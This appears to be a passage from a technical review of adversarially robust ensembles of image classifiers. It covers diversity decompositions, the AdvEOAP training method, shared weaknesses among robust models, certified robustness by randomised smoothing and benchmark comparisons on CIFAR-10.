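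### Three kinds of diversity in one formula

Guo and colleagues tried to define diversity by its effect on the ensemble's loss. They take the average of the members' worst-case losses and subtract the worst-case loss of the averaged output. The difference is how much combining the members reduces the worst-case loss.

They proved that calculating this difference exactly is NP-hard, even for two ReLU networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They therefore assumed that each network is approximately linear within the budget, as GAL implicitly does.

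For squared loss with target y, let e_j = |f_j(x) − y| be member j's error on the clean image, and let a_j be the size of its gradient. For a per-pixel budget, this size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The worst perturbation then raises the member's loss to (e_j + εa_j)². Let f̄, e and a be the ensemble's own output, error and gradient size. Expanding the squares gives three kinds of diversity:

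$$\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2\\
\text{gradient:}\quad & \tfrac{\epsilon^2}{m}\sum_j (a_j^2 - a^2)\\
\text{cross:}\quad & \tfrac{2\epsilon}{m}\sum_j (a_j e_j - a e)
\end{aligned}$$

The ensemble's worst-case loss is the members' average worst-case loss minus these three terms. Prediction diversity doesn't depend on the perturbation budget, so it matters most when the budget is small, and the other two terms matter more as the budget grows.

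The terms can also conflict, as when one member is accurate but has a steep gradient and the other is less accurate but completely flat. The table compares such a pair with two similar members whose gradients are perpendicular, for perturbations with Euclidean length at most ε = 0.2.

| Quantity | Similar members, perpendicular gradients | One accurate and steep, one inaccurate and flat |
|---|---|---|
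| Clean errors | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.4 |
| Gradient sizes | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Average worst-case loss of the members | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0.040 |
| Gradient diversity | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Cross diversity | 0.023 | −0.080 |
| Worst-case loss of the ensemble | 0.117 | 0.160 |

The second pair has more prediction diversity and more gradient diversity, but its negative cross diversity cancels both. Because squared loss is convex, the three terms can't add up to less than zero, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, though it can be higher than the loss of its best member.

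More gradient diversity isn't always desirable either. Doubling the length of every gradient quadruples the diversity term but also makes every member easier to fool. Conversely, a smoothness penalty like the one in TRS can reduce gradient diversity while making the ensemble more robust.

Guo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for measuring diversity only by the cosine between gradients. They built two pairs of linear models with the same cosine and the same average worst-case loss, but ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2. They also trained up to 12 small networks on two CIFAR-10 classes. As they added networks, the ensemble's loss kept falling while the average cosine stayed almost constant.

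That experiment is weaker evidence against the cosine than the linear example is, because in the linear model behind the √M factor, a larger ensemble is already harder to fool at any fixed cosine below 1.

For cross-entropy with two classes, the formula contains only gradient diversity and cross diversity. In this case, cross diversity measures how much each member's prediction on its own worst perturbation differs from the ensemble's prediction on the ensemble's worst perturbation.

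### Orthogonal predictions on attacked images

Guo and colleagues based AdvEOAP on this formula, applying ADP's idea to adversarial examples instead of clean images. At each step, AdvEOAP runs PGD against every member and trains each member to classify its own perturbed image correctly. It also adds entropy and volume terms much like ADP's, computed on those images.

During training, each member predicts on a different perturbed image, but a real attacker must submit the same image to every member. The training does not directly require the members' predictions to differ on that shared image. The formula connects the two situations only where its linear approximation holds.

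These are some of the white-box results for eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 0.03:

| Ensemble | 40-step PGD | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 4.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| TRS | 37.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 46.6% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| AdvEOAP | 52.9% | 48.3% | 47.9% |

GAL and ADP without adversarial training scored about zero. AutoAttack was slightly stronger than MORA against every ensemble in the table, so MORA's earlier advantage did not hold in these tests.

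The diversity term accounts for only a small part of AdvEOAP's lead over ADP with adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD, ADP with adversarial training kept 44.2% accuracy, AdvEOAP without the diversity term kept 50.8%, and the full method kept 52.0%, so the term contributed 1.2 points of the 7.8-point lead. This gain seems reliable, since its reported variation was only about 0.3 points, and the term lengthened each training epoch by just 1.3%.

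### Robust classifiers share weaknesses

Adversarial training may make members more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. Each group contained two convolutional networks and two transformers.

To compare two classifiers, the researchers replaced each entry of the loss gradient with +1, −1 or 0, using 0 for entries close to zero, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two maps. It was consistently positive for pairs of robust classifiers, but near zero for pairs of ordinary classifiers and for pairs with one of each. The robust classifiers were sensitive mainly to changes in the parts of the image that showed the object.

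The transfer test used ten steps of PGD at 4/255 and 500 images that every classifier had classified correctly. Attacks on one robust classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images on average. That rate is low, but even direct attacks fooled the robust classifiers on only 14% to 42% of images. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's direct failure rate gives an average of about 18%. Direct attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every image, but the resulting adversarial examples fooled the other ordinary classifiers on only 2.8%.

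Adversarial training leaves fewer successful perturbations, but a larger share of them fool several networks. An ensemble of robust members can still be much harder to fool than an ordinary one, though there is less room for diversity to improve it. Some shared vulnerability is probably unavoidable, because robust members all have to use features that remain predictive under attack.

Overlap was greater among three robust image encoders used with the same language model to answer questions about pictures. Attacks on one encoder, SimCLIP, fooled the system on 11.8% of images when it used another, FARE, compared with 13.8% for direct attacks on FARE. All three encoders are adversarially fine-tuned versions of the same kind of network, CLIP, which may explain much of this overlap.

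Wang and colleagues also report an average transfer success of 80.4%, but that figure is for purifiers, which are meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. It doesn't measure transfer between adversarially trained classifiers.

Evidence from shared training data supports the same conclusion. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned a pool of eight language models on text from DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to break them all fell from 5.4 to 4.1. In another pool, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the models fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. A common teacher caused these drops, as in their MNIST tests, but the study included no adversarially trained classifiers.

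### Proofs instead of attacks

A certificate proves that no adversarial examples exist within a given distance of an input, whereas an attack can miss some that do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), several of whom also wrote *TRS*, studied certificates for diverse ensembles in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*.

Their approach builds on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and returns the most frequent prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning class on a fraction p of the noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than

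$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a large sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability. The ensemble first combines its members' outputs for each noisy copy, and the smoothing then applies to the combined classifier.

Diversity can help by raising p. Suppose σ is 0.25 and each of three members is right on 90% of noisy copies. Each member alone has a certified radius of 0.32. If the members err independently, a majority vote is right on 97.2% of copies and the radius grows to 0.48. If they all err on the same copies, the radius stays at 0.32.

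Yang, Li and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles had only marginally better certified robustness than single networks. They proved that an ensemble of sufficiently smooth models needs diverse gradients and large confidence margins to be certifiably robust. Their training method rewards both, and it achieved higher certified accuracy than earlier single networks and ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

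Most of the certified gain over a single network therefore came from the new training and not from averaging alone. But that gain can't all be attributed to diversity, because the training also increases the members' margins, and a larger margin would help a single smoothed network too.

These certificates cover perturbations up to a given L2 length, so they aren't directly comparable with AutoAttack results at 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, a per-pixel change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. A certified radius of 0.32 guarantees safety only against per-pixel changes of up to about 1.5/255.

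### Compared with plain ensembles and larger networks

Three of the newer methods have a plain robust ensemble as a baseline, and the table compares each method's ensemble with that baseline on CIFAR-10. The attacks differ between rows, so only results within a row can be compared fairly.

| Method | Attack on the combined output | Plain robust ensemble | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE, three ResNets | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 18.4% | 20.8% |
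| CCE, three small networks | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 25.5% | 31.9% |
| CEAT, three ResNet-20s | 20-step PGD, 0.031 | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| AdvEOAP, eight ResNet-20s | Auto-PGD, 0.03 | 50.8% | 52.0% |

Ordinary training choices can change accuracy under attack by more than any of these gains. Under PGD at about the same budget, an adversarially trained ensemble of three ResNets without added diversity training had 43.8% accuracy in Bui and colleagues' tests, 48.2% in Yang and colleagues' DVERGE tests and 56.4% in Li and colleagues' tests.

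Adding members also brought small gains. With Bui and colleagues' ResNets, a plain ensemble of three adversarially trained networks was 2.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack than a single one, but required three times the computation at prediction time. A fourth member raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.8% to 53.2%.

By 2024, a single network led the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 20 points more than CEAT with four members. Much of the gap probably comes from scale and data. Leading single models have hundreds of millions of weights and train on large numbers of generated images, while a ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights.

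A fairer test would compare a diverse ensemble with one larger network that uses the same total computation and training data. The main comparisons for CCE, CEAT and AdvEOAP instead use ensembles of the same size or, for CCE, a single network the size of one member.
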